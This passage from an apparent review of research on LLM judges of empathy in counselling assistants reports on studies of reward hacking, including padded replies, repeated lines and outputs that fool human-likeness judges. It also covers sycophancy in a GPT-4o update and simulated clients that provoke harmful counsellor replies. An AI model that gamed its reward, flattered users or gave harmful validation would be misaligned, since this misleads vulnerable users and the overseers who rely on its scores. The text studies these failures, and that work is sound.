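The psychologists' comments also support the suspicion that assistants avoid difficult work. One wrote that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone" and steered away from deeper emotional or behavioural change. This is more direct evidence than a count of strategies because it comes from a clinician who read the conversations, but it is one person's opinion. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too easy to work with, because the patients shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once. MindEval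 is therefore a better test of empty validation than of handling an uncooperative client.

### A circular session with nearly full marks

A judge that reads a whole conversation may still miss that it keeps returning to the same points. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 conversations in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of them on six five-point scales, and two automated judges, GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, used the same scales.

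The judges' scores correlated modestly with the experts' on depth (0.37 and 0.31) and progress (0.43 and 0.54). No correlation exceeded 0.17 on coherence, naturalness, empathy or use of the method. Disagreement between the experts can't explain the low correlations on use of the method, since their weighted kappa on it was 0.79.

The result for empathy is harder to interpret. GPT-5-Nano gave its own conversations an average of 4.90 out of 5, and GLM-5 gave them 4.98. The experts' averages for two of the other models were above 4.9. When nearly every score is a 5, the correlation between two raters can be near zero even if they judge empathy the same way.

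Two sessions show differences in quality that the correlations can obscure. In the better one, the counsellor explored several topics and helped the client find a way to pause when intrusive thoughts came. In the worse one, the counsellor kept replying with some version of "That sounds like a solid plan" while the client restated the same breathing exercise.

| Session and rater | Empathy | Progress | Depth | Use of the method | Coherence | Naturalness | Total |
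|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better session, human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| Better session, judge | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| Worse session, human | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Worse session, judge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 29 |

The judge preferred the circular session and gave it full marks for progress, one of the two scales on which judges and experts generally agreed best. This is a clear case of a judge crediting supportive phrases that brought no progress. But Meng and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate a contrast, and GPT-5-Nano is a small model, so this example doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

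The experts may instead have valued open questions, which invite more than a yes or no. Llama and Phi asked mostly open questions and received the highest human scores for empathy (4.97 and 4.95). With only six models, other differences between them could explain these scores, but the scores do fit the idea that experts see curiosity, as well as comfort, as a sign of empathy.

### Harm in a caring voice

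A conversation can move forward, use the client's own details and still harm the client. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) classifies this harm by type, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependency, and by the counsellor's role in it. An "enabler", for example, may leave a client's dangerous false belief uncorrected.

In one example, a client reports that their partner reads their messages, and later adds that the partner now tracks their location. The counsellor gently wonders whether noticing these things so often is part of a pattern in how the client experiences the relationship. This turns the partner's surveillance into a question about the client's perception, but the reply could still pass a check for warmth or specificity because its tone is thoughtful and it refers to what the client said. The example has a severity of 4 out of 5.

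Human annotators agreed less about this kind of harm than about most others. Lee and colleagues suggest that even trained clinicians can overlook it. Some annotators may also have considered the counsellor's question a legitimate way to explore the problem, especially if they thought the counsellor would return to the partner's behaviour later.

To find such failures, a language model played clients who tried to draw harmful replies out of eight counsellor models. It could revise its approach up to five times, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results. Between 91% and nearly 100% of attempts eventually succeeded. These figures do not estimate how often ordinary clients would receive harmful replies, because the simulated clients were trying to provoke them. In single-turn conversations, the success rate fell from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1 and from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so tests of single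 replies would have missed most of these failures.

The counsellors also scored well for clinical comprehension and appropriateness, averaging 0.96 out of 1 across the eight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a perfect score, although 94% of the attempts against it succeeded. A high score for understanding the client therefore can't replace a separate assessment of harm.

### From scores to outcomes

The clients in all four studies were simulated, so the studies cannot show whether conversations with higher scores help real clients more. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that any set of clinical criteria is only a proxy for better patient outcomes, which are hard to measure for human therapists too. Agreement with clinicians makes a judge's scores a better proxy, but the scores still don't measure outcomes. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts' ratings barely agreed with those of the people who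 had received the support.

A direct test would measure real clients' symptoms before and after counselling and have a judge score the transcripts without seeing those measurements. The judge's scores should predict improvement better than the clients' initial symptoms do alone. Researchers already use recordings of human counselling to develop judges, and these recordings could provide a first test if they came with symptom measurements.

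Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation. Someone who is already recovering may, like a compliant simulated client, be more open and easier to talk to, which could raise the counsellor's score even if the counsellor didn't cause the recovery. Randomly assigning clients to assistants that a judge had scored differently would deal with this, provided that clinicians had first checked that every assistant was safe to use.

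## What happens when assistants are trained against these judges

A judge that slightly overrates warm phrases does limited damage when it is used only for grading. If it adds 0.2 points to every warm reply, no system's average rises by more than 0.2, and the ranking changes only between replies that were within 0.2 points of each other. In training, the scores keep shaping the assistant's new replies, so the effect of this error can build up.

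In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a message several times, a grader scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $r(x,y)$ is the score for reply $y$ to message $x$. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant has drifted from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Developers include this penalty partly because a grader's scores become less trustworthy as the replies become less ordinary. The best solution has a simple form:

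$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the reply with the higher reward. In two of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' preference datasets, raters slightly preferred agreement, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.36 points for the more agreeable reply. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that lead multiplies the reply's odds by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37. If the starting model wrote the more agreeable reply half the time, the fully trained assistant would write it 97% of the time.

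At least two of the experiments below set $\beta$ at 0.01 or lower, so the penalty restrains the assistant much less than in this calculation, and the result depends heavily on when training stops. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares replies to the same message with one another. In its standard form, it divides the differences between their scores by the spread of those scores, so a group of replies that differ by 0.05 points can change the assistant as much as a group that differ by a full point. If all the replies show the same understanding, a slight bias in the judge towards warm wording determines which ones the training reinforces.

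### Why wording comes first

Suppose a judge gives a reply 0.4 points for a caring phrase and 0.6 for an accurate reading of the person's situation. The starting model includes a caring phrase in 30% of its replies and an accurate reading in 1%, and the two occur independently. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formula above.

| Drift penalty ($\beta$) | Replies with a caring phrase | Replies with an accurate reading | Share of the reward gain due to wording |
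|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | |
| 0.4 | 54% | 4% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 17% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 80% | 36% |

When the penalty on drift from the starting model is strong, most of the gain comes from wording, even though the judge gives more weight to substance. Changing the wording requires less drift because the starting model already produces the rewarded wording often. Making a feature appear in every reply requires a drift of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of replies that had it before training. That is 1.2 for the caring phrase and 4.6 for the accurate reading.

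With a weaker penalty, substance catches up, so training against a judge that rewards substance can eventually produce it. But two simplifications make the example too optimistic. It ignores that a real reply can contain ten caring phrases, and a judge that credits each one keeps rewarding more of them. It also ignores that the algorithm can reinforce only what the assistant writes. Among groups of eight replies, 94% would include some replies with a caring phrase and some without, but only 8% would include at least one accurate reading.

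### A small judge and its weaknesses

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that a judge's scores and the quality of the replies moved in opposite directions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict the next line of everyday conversations, and used another copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared each prediction with what the person had said and scored it on how similar its meaning was and how much of the same information it contained, but not on empathy.

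The combined score, out of 2, rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering. But the models got worse at predicting people's real lines. The average log-probability they assigned to those lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it (closer to zero is better). Two annotators compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones. The untrained model's lines beat the real ones 36.5% of the time, and the judge-trained models' lines never did.

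The trained models wrote very long replies, needlessly reaffirmed details of the conversation, asked superfluous questions and repeated recent lines word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. The completeness score probably encouraged the length, since a longer reply is more likely to include the missing information. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

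Some of these tricks resemble good support. For example, the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study valued questions that encouraged the person to say more, but a judge that checks only whether a reply contains a question would also credit an unnecessary one.

Gandhi and colleagues had checked their judge before training. They kept only the two criteria on which the scores of a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated above 0.5 with human scores. The small judge's scores in turn correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. These checks could not cover the strange replies that training later produced.

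The tricks, which came from training against the small judge, were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5. This is encouraging, but training against Claude itself might have produced tricks that exploit its own weaknesses. The researchers did not try this because of the cost.

### Reward designs for an empathetic companion

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025, *Echo-N1*) encountered a preference for length while training a companion chatbot at the company NatureSelect. They trained two reward models on the same preference pairs for empathy. One, based on WorldPM, gave each reply a single number. The other, a generative model, wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better of two replies.

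When WorldPM supplied the reward, the assistant's replies grew within a few steps until they hit the maximum length. WorldPM had outperformed the generative model on held-out pairs, picking the preferred reply in 98.0% of them against 93.3%, although the generative model was counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. The preferred replies in the training data had usually been longer, often for good reason, and WorldPM had learned to rely on length itself. The held-out pairs could not expose this because they came from the same kind of data, where choosing the longer reply was usually right.

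Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to how they used WorldPM. Instead of its raw score, they rewarded the probability that the assistant's reply was better than a fixed reference answer. This delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Turning the probability into a yes-or-no reward also delayed the start, but neither change prevented reward hacking.

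They suggest that a good reference keeps the assistant searching among useful replies. The Bradley–Terry formula points to another reason. A reply that scores four points above the reference already has a 0.98 probability of beating it, so more padding can raise that probability by at most 0.02, and adds nothing under a yes-or-no reward. Padding can still raise the reward for a reply that falls just short of the reference, which may be why the problem came back.

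Training with the generative model was stable, but it always used a reference answer and a yes-or-no reward, alongside a second reward for sounding human. The written reasoning may have helped, though the comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of these other features.

The second reward is an even closer parallel to the distinction between wording and substance. One version of its judge was given only the reply, and another also received the conversation. The reply-only judge correctly distinguished human from machine writing in 91% of ordinary test cases and 91% of deliberately difficult ones, while the judge with the conversation scored 89% and 31%. Yet training against the reply-only judge produced natural-sounding lines that ignored the logic of the conversation, and only the other judge was usable. Training against an empathy judge that can score a reply without the person's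 message risks the same failure.

Stronger judges did not solve this problem. When the researchers prompted leading models to recognise human-sounding text, the assistant learned to write strange outputs that these models wrongly judged to sound human. On a set of difficult cases collected from such outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 12.5% of the time, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. These models had also done no better than guessing on ordinary text, so they were already poor at recognising human-sounding text before the assistant was trained against them.

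The finished assistant succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for its starting model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those conversations and had also written the graded replies used to train the empathy reward model, so the improvement could partly reflect Gemini's preferences.

### PERM and the cost of misunderstanding

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, designed a reward that makes understanding harder to replace with good phrasing. The assistant first writes an analysis of the person's situation, then the reply. An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores the analysis for how well it grasps the person's feelings and needs ($u$), and scores the reply for how well it expresses that understanding ($e$) and how the person would probably receive it ($v$). A fourth score, $q$, covers the overall quality of the reply and drops for repetition or flattery. All four run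 from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{u} + \frac{1}{e} + \frac{1}{v}} - 0.5\,(1 - q)$$

The first term is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A reply with perfect scores for expression and reception but 0.2 for understanding would have an ordinary average of 0.73. Its harmonic mean is 0.43, below the 0.60 of a reply that scores 0.6 on all three. The term's weakness is that the understanding score applies to the analysis, which the person never sees. An assistant could write a perceptive analysis followed by stock comfort, which only the other scores could penalize.

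On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence scored by a language model, training with PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100, while training with a general-purpose reward model raised it to 62.3. Removing the understanding score from PERM also reduced its result to 62.3, but removing the expression score lowered it by only 0.4 points. Removing the quality penalty raised warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered the overall score to 64.9. The design of the reward appears to affect whether training adds warmth at the expense of other skills, at least as scored by another judge.

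In a blinded study, 68 participants confirmed part of the gain. They preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's on empathy in 62.5% of comparisons on conversations like those used in training, and in 68.8% on EQ-Bench3. Against the general-purpose reward model, PERM won 50.0% and 66.7%, with margins of error of about ten points. So on conversations like those used in training, the psychological design had no visible advantage in empathy over the general-purpose reward model, though participants preferred PERM there for overall emotional intelligence (61.1%).

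### CARE and its three judges

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, introduce CARE, a method that changes the criteria as the conversation proceeds. Before each reply, a small model writes a new rubric that divides the weight between cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, the same three kinds as in EMPA. It learned to do this partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. An automated judge then scores the assistant's possible replies against the rubric.

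The researchers added CARE to two existing training systems, RLVER and MICA, which both have the assistant talk to simulated users. The table shows scores on EMPA's overall index for assistants that all started from Qwen2.5-7B. The CARE column shows results for the version built on RLVER.

| Evaluating judge | Untrained | PERM | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 17.2 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
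| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

All three judges rank CARE first, but its lead over MICA ranges from 13 to 55 points. A smaller DeepSeek model supplied the rewards during training, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the least independent of the three judges. On EMPA, PERM scored no higher than the untrained model under two of the judges, perhaps because it was trained on single replies and EMPA uses long conversations. On EQ-Bench3, PERM scored higher than the untrained model under all three.

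Human evaluators also preferred CARE. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds, who did not know which system had written which reply, chose the best of three replies to sampled conversations. They picked CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This supports the ranking more firmly than the index scores do. But the annotators did not compare CARE with the untrained model, and they were not the people seeking support.

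The reward still often disagrees with human preferences. On 166 pairs of replies kept out of training, CARE's rubrics favoured the reply people had chosen in 59.4% of cases and the other reply in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. Longer training would give an assistant many chances to exploit disagreements between the rubrics and people.

The weights may also have shifted less than the idea suggests. On average, affective empathy had the largest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. The training conversations were apparently only eight turns long, so affective empathy would have had the largest weight for nearly all of each one. Even so, automated labels indicate that the MICA version paraphrased less, asked more questions, offered more new interpretations and gave more information, rather than simply becoming more soothing.

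### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known deployed case, which involved real users' ratings, was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

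OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreement. As in the worked example, the balance of weights changed. OpenAI also said that users' saved memories made the problem worse in some cases.

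This is evidence about user feedback as a reward. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was or whether an automated judge supplied any of the reward, so the episode can't count as a case of an assistant exploiting a judge. If the primary signal came from a reward model or judge, that grader was restraining sycophancy.

The checks before release also failed to stop the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI again does not say how much of the offline evaluation relied on automated judges.

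Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of failure wherever training rewards the next reply. Their paper, *Position*, argues for optimising assistants for long-term well-being. Training rewards a soothing or agreeable reply at once, but later effects, such as regret or a repaired relationship, may take weeks to appear and rarely reach the training data. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it would apply equally to an automated judge that scores one reply at a time.

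### Does warmth itself reduce reliability?

Even if a judge measured warmth perfectly, training against it could make an assistant less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making models warmer reduces their accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on real chatbot conversations with the replies rewritten to sound warmer. The models learned by imitating these replies, without any reward from a judge, so the study is about warmth rather than reward hacking.

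The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points.

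To check whether fine-tuning itself was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied with a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data with 15,870 conversations instead of 1,617 and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. One version of the data kept the original chatbot replies, with no change of tone. The table shows the average percentage-point change across the three models, calculated from the published scores.

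| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −3.3 | +5.0 |

On average, training on the warm rewrites lowered test scores about as much as training on the original replies, or less. The MASK averages are weak evidence because changes in individual models ranged from −26 to +34 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the decline comes from training on chat logs that differ from the tests.

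Their control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations can do harm without any added warmth. It doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study didn't lose accuracy. The original replies came from older versions of ChatGPT, and newer models trained on them may have picked up their mistakes. Cold rewriting may have helped accuracy by making the replies more direct. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their two styles may differ in more than warmth.

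The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and a model that softens the truth when writing a paragraph may still pick the right option. Their sycophancy test left almost no room for a decline, because the untrained models gave non-sycophantic answers only 4% to 6% of the time. The reply therefore provides little evidence against the claim that warmth increases sycophancy.

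Another experiment in the same reply gives some support to a narrower version of the original finding. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset that matched the tests more closely, and the general damage mostly disappeared. But training on uniformly warm replies still lowered honesty on MASK in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Varying the tone with the task, firm for false claims and warm for emotional support, gave better results, with changes of −8, +20 and −6 points. Settling the dispute would require training the same models on warm, cold and original versions of the same conversations, then scoring their free-text answers.

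Studies also disagree about safety. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into harmful output. They propose training data in which the assistant stays warm and calms a disagreeable user, which should help models learn to be warm without giving in.

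Shi and colleagues also reran PERM's training on Qwen2.5-7B, with a different small judge, and tested the resulting model for reliability. Its empathy score on CounselBench questions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. The MASK decline is about eight of 125 items and could be chance. The TriviaQA decline is less likely to be chance, but it comes from one model and one run, with no comparison model trained on a reward without empathy. CARE's developers found little loss of general ability in their own assistants, but they tested coding, mathematics and instruction following, not factual recall or agreement with false beliefs.

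## Attempts to build judges that look past wording

Behaviour checklists, direction-based scores and rewards that compare a reply with a reference answer each address part of the problem. Researchers have also given judges more detailed instructions, combined several judges, trained a judge on corrected scores and adjusted the reward itself. Most of these methods improved agreement with some standard, but the standards differ greatly in how well they measure understanding.

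### Guidelines that describe each score

In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) had language models rate the working relationship between counsellor and client. The twelve questions cover agreement on goals, agreement on how to pursue them, and the emotional bond. These are harder to rate than a visible behaviour, because something like a bond can't be identified from a single sentence.

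The detailed guidelines describe what justifies each score from 1 to 5 on each question. They start from a neutral 3, so a judge needs evidence to score a session higher. The general guidelines use the same five levels for every question, from substantial evidence against the statement to substantial evidence for it. The table shows each judge's average correlation with the experts. For the last column, judges also had to cite evidence from the conversation.

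| Judge | No guidelines | General | Detailed | Detailed, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper reports that moving from general to detailed guidelines raised the correlation between the judges' and experts' scores by 23.61% on average. The averages in the table imply a smaller rise of about 16%, ranging from 4% for GLM-4 to 26% for GPT-4. The larger figure may come from averaging the gains on individual questions. Even at the best correlation, 0.50, the judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the experts' scores (0.50²). GPT-4 improved much more on goals (0.33 to 0.50) than on the emotional bond (0.40 to 0.44).

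The three experts who scored the 79 test sessions had also helped to write the guidelines, so a judge given the guidelines was working from the experts' own scoring manual. The gain shows that models can follow such a manual, but not that their scores would match those of clinicians who had never seen it. The sessions also involved only four counsellors and eight clients.

Unlike the studies of simulated conversations, this one had real clients, who also rated their own well-being. In sessions the experts had not rated, GPT-4's scores for the working relationship correlated with the clients' well-being ratings at about 0.30. This modest correlation links the scores to something that matters outside the transcript, but clients who already felt better may have been easier to work with.

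### Questions from the experts' own instruments

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) studied 195 simulated conversations from one German university. Medical students discussed a tick bite or a vaccination, and trainee teachers talked with parents. An expert gave each student an overall mark from 1 to 5.

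Small language models scored each transcript on qualities such as paraphrasing, many of them taken from instruments the experts used. A statistical model was then trained to predict the expert's mark from these scores and some measures of voice and facial expression. When it was trained on two of the collections and tested on the third, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' marks. The "in-domain" figure of 0.42 comes from training on four-fifths of a collection and testing on the remaining fifth.

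Conversations from other courses were more useful than those from the same course, but there were also more of them. With equal amounts of training data, the outside conversations still gave 0.51. However, when Hallmen and André used only the judges' scores and tested both approaches on the same conversations, the results differed by only 0.006. Both headline figures also use the same judges, so comparing them tests the source of the training data, not whether the experts' questions make a better judge.

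Gemma 3 12B's scores predicted the marks better when it rated qualities from the experts' instruments (0.42) than when it rated generic qualities such as empathy and clarity (0.32). The prompt based on the experts' instruments was also longer and had more questions, which may explain part of the gain.

Adding the instruments' descriptions of each score level improved the result by only 0.004, whereas such descriptions helped Li, Lu and colleagues' judges considerably. The difference may be because "paraphrasing" is fairly clear without explanation, while "mutual liking", one of the questions about the counselling relationship, is not.

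On the two medical collections, the predictions agreed with the experts more closely (0.49 and 0.52) than the people playing the patient or parent did (0.33 and 0.47). But the predictions were much better at ranking students than at matching the experts' marks. The average prediction was 3.28 for students the experts gave a 2 and only 3.94 for students they gave a 5.

The techniques in these instruments include naming emotions and offering support, which stock phrases can imitate. Using the experts' questions makes a judge look for what experts look for, but the judge may still not check whether a named emotion is the right one. The judges also scored trainees, not fluent AI replies.

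### When every reply scores near the top

A judge can't help anyone choose between replies if it gives nearly all of them a 9. In *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, the judge gave 57 conversations an average of 8.49 out of 10. Replacing the ten-point scale with strict yes-or-no criteria lowered the average to 7.14, spread the scores out, and changed the order of the three models. However, the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, and each model had only 19 conversations.

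In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues offer a way to tell whether the rubric or the judge is at fault. They tested a rubric that scores conversations by counting problems. Each conversation starts with 10 points and loses two each time the assistant clearly contradicts itself, and one for each jarring change of tone or contradiction of something the user said.

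This rubric reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85%, and they gave identical scores in 19 of 20 cases. It barely changed the results of Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues conclude that some ceilings come from a vague rubric and can be fixed with clearer wording, while others need a more capable judge.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) is more favorable to cheap judges. It found that a rubric makes the judge's ability matter much less on general tasks. On six questions without a rubric, the judges gave nearly every answer about 0.85 out of 1, and the answers' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 elsewhere. The judges were also very consistent when they rescored these answers, because they gave nearly all of them the same score each time.

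Judges can score consistently without separating good replies from bad ones. Neither of the care-home replies contradicts itself, so under the counting rubric every judge could give a 10 to both the stock comfort and the plain reply about the sister's remark. A clearer rubric can separate two replies only if it measures something on which they differ.

Huang, Liu and colleagues identified one such quality, "advice restraint", which means not rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on it than GPT-4.1, but only 0.32 points lower on average across all nine qualities. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its advice restraint score by 3.46 points, or by about half as much when two other judges scored it. Advice restraint still doesn't require understanding, since a reply can hold back advice and offer only platitudes.

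The evidence that these scores match people's experience is weak. On 64 real support conversations, the judges' combined scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. A measure that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15. Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that people agree too little about emotional support to provide a standard. The researchers rely partly on agreement among automated judges from different companies.

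That agreement could come from a shared preference for certain wording. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that methods using only the surface form of answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The paper proposes that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and change it when a small edit alters that quality. The swap tests apply the second requirement to empathy.

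### One judge or several

Combining judges can cancel out their individual quirks. Genovese and colleagues describe a panel of smaller models whose agreement with human ratings of answers to trivia questions reached a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4 alone. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that, on three of four general benchmarks, adding a second judge improved reliability more than any number of extra test questions could.

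The advantage did not appear in the 2026 study of replies to people with psychosis. The researchers adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of such patients and had four models answer each one. Two people rated all 64 replies using seven yes-or-no questions about faults such as validating a delusion or failing to suggest professional help. They agreed at a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their differences to produce one set of answers.

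| Judge | Kappa with the human answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority of the three judges | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

The difference between the best judge and the jury is too small to matter. A majority vote lets two weaker judges overrule a stronger one, which may have offset any gain from using a jury.

Agreement varied widely between questions, which the overall figures don't show. The jury agreed with the human answers almost perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help (0.97), but poorly on whether it encouraged or added to the delusion (0.34). In one reply to someone who believed that hostile forces were after their powers, Llama advised creating a protective barrier, which could be "physical or metaphysical". The reply closely followed the details of the person's story, so a judge that only looked for personal details might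 have rewarded it.

The right response also depends on the condition. These criteria treat asking further questions about a delusion as a fault, whereas general empathy rubrics often reward questions. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two human raters had no clinical training, so the kappas measure agreement with lay raters who had been given instructions.

### What an average can hide

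*aipsy-judge* makes the strongest case against averaging. Its three judges, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3,000 AI messages about mental health, companionship and coaching. The rubric defines empathy as attunement and caps performative validation at 3 out of 5. The judges still agreed less on empathy (alpha of 0.24) than on any of the other five qualities, though they agreed well on whether a message involved a crisis (0.80).

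Some of the disagreement between judges was systematic. Gemini marked 9.7% of crisis replies as failures, while GPT and Claude marked 26.7% and 30.8%. Gemini also scored replies from its own model family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Averaging the judges' scores includes a lenient judge's bias in every result and hides the disagreement.

In the most serious example, the assistant responded warmly to a user at immediate risk of self-harm but did not involve the parent who was there or suggest other help. Gemini gave the reply 5 for both empathy and crisis handling. The reply's average empathy score was above 4, while a psychologist gave the reply 0.

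The overall results are less one-sided than this example. The table shows each judge's ICC with the psychologist and, where the paper gives it, the approximate number of messages scored.

| Quality | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Crisis handling (11) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Advice safety (24) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
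| Boundary safety (109) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Affective complexity (52) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Averaging the judges did better than every individual judge on two qualities and nearly as well as the best on a third. It did much worse than the best judge on empathy and crisis handling, though the crisis result is based on only about 11 messages. The results support choosing judges separately for each quality more than avoiding averages altogether.

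In the paper, Keido Labs weighted the judges differently for each quality. For empathy, Claude received 60% of the weight, GPT 25% and Gemini 15%. The company then trained an open model, Gemma 4, to reproduce the weighted scores. Gemma's intraclass correlation with those scores on empathy rose from 0.50 to 0.71.

But the target is still a weighted average of the original judges' scores. All three judges gave the self-harm reply at least 4 for empathy, so the target could not fall below 4, whereas the psychologist gave the reply 0. The paper acknowledges this limit and concludes that removing the judges' shared blind spot will require training on human judgements.

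The human standard is also narrow because it comes from one psychologist, who works for Keido Labs and helped design the rubric. The company kept this psychologist's ratings out of the training data but used them to choose the weights, so they aren't a fully independent test of the weighted scores.

### A reward with visible parts

An ordinary reward model produces one number and doesn't show what raised it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, a paper from September, built a reward whose parts people can inspect. They turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, into 329 scored items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

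$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the reply's score on item $k$, such as overstating certainty, and $w_k$ is that item's weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a language model score a set of replies on every item and separately rank the same replies using the constitution as a guide. They then calculated which weights best predicted the rankings.

Measuring sycophancy required a special method, because a reply that agrees with the user may be right. The grader compared the original reply with new replies to the same message after the user's opinion had been removed from it. A model that praises a poem only when the user says they like it receives a high sycophancy score.

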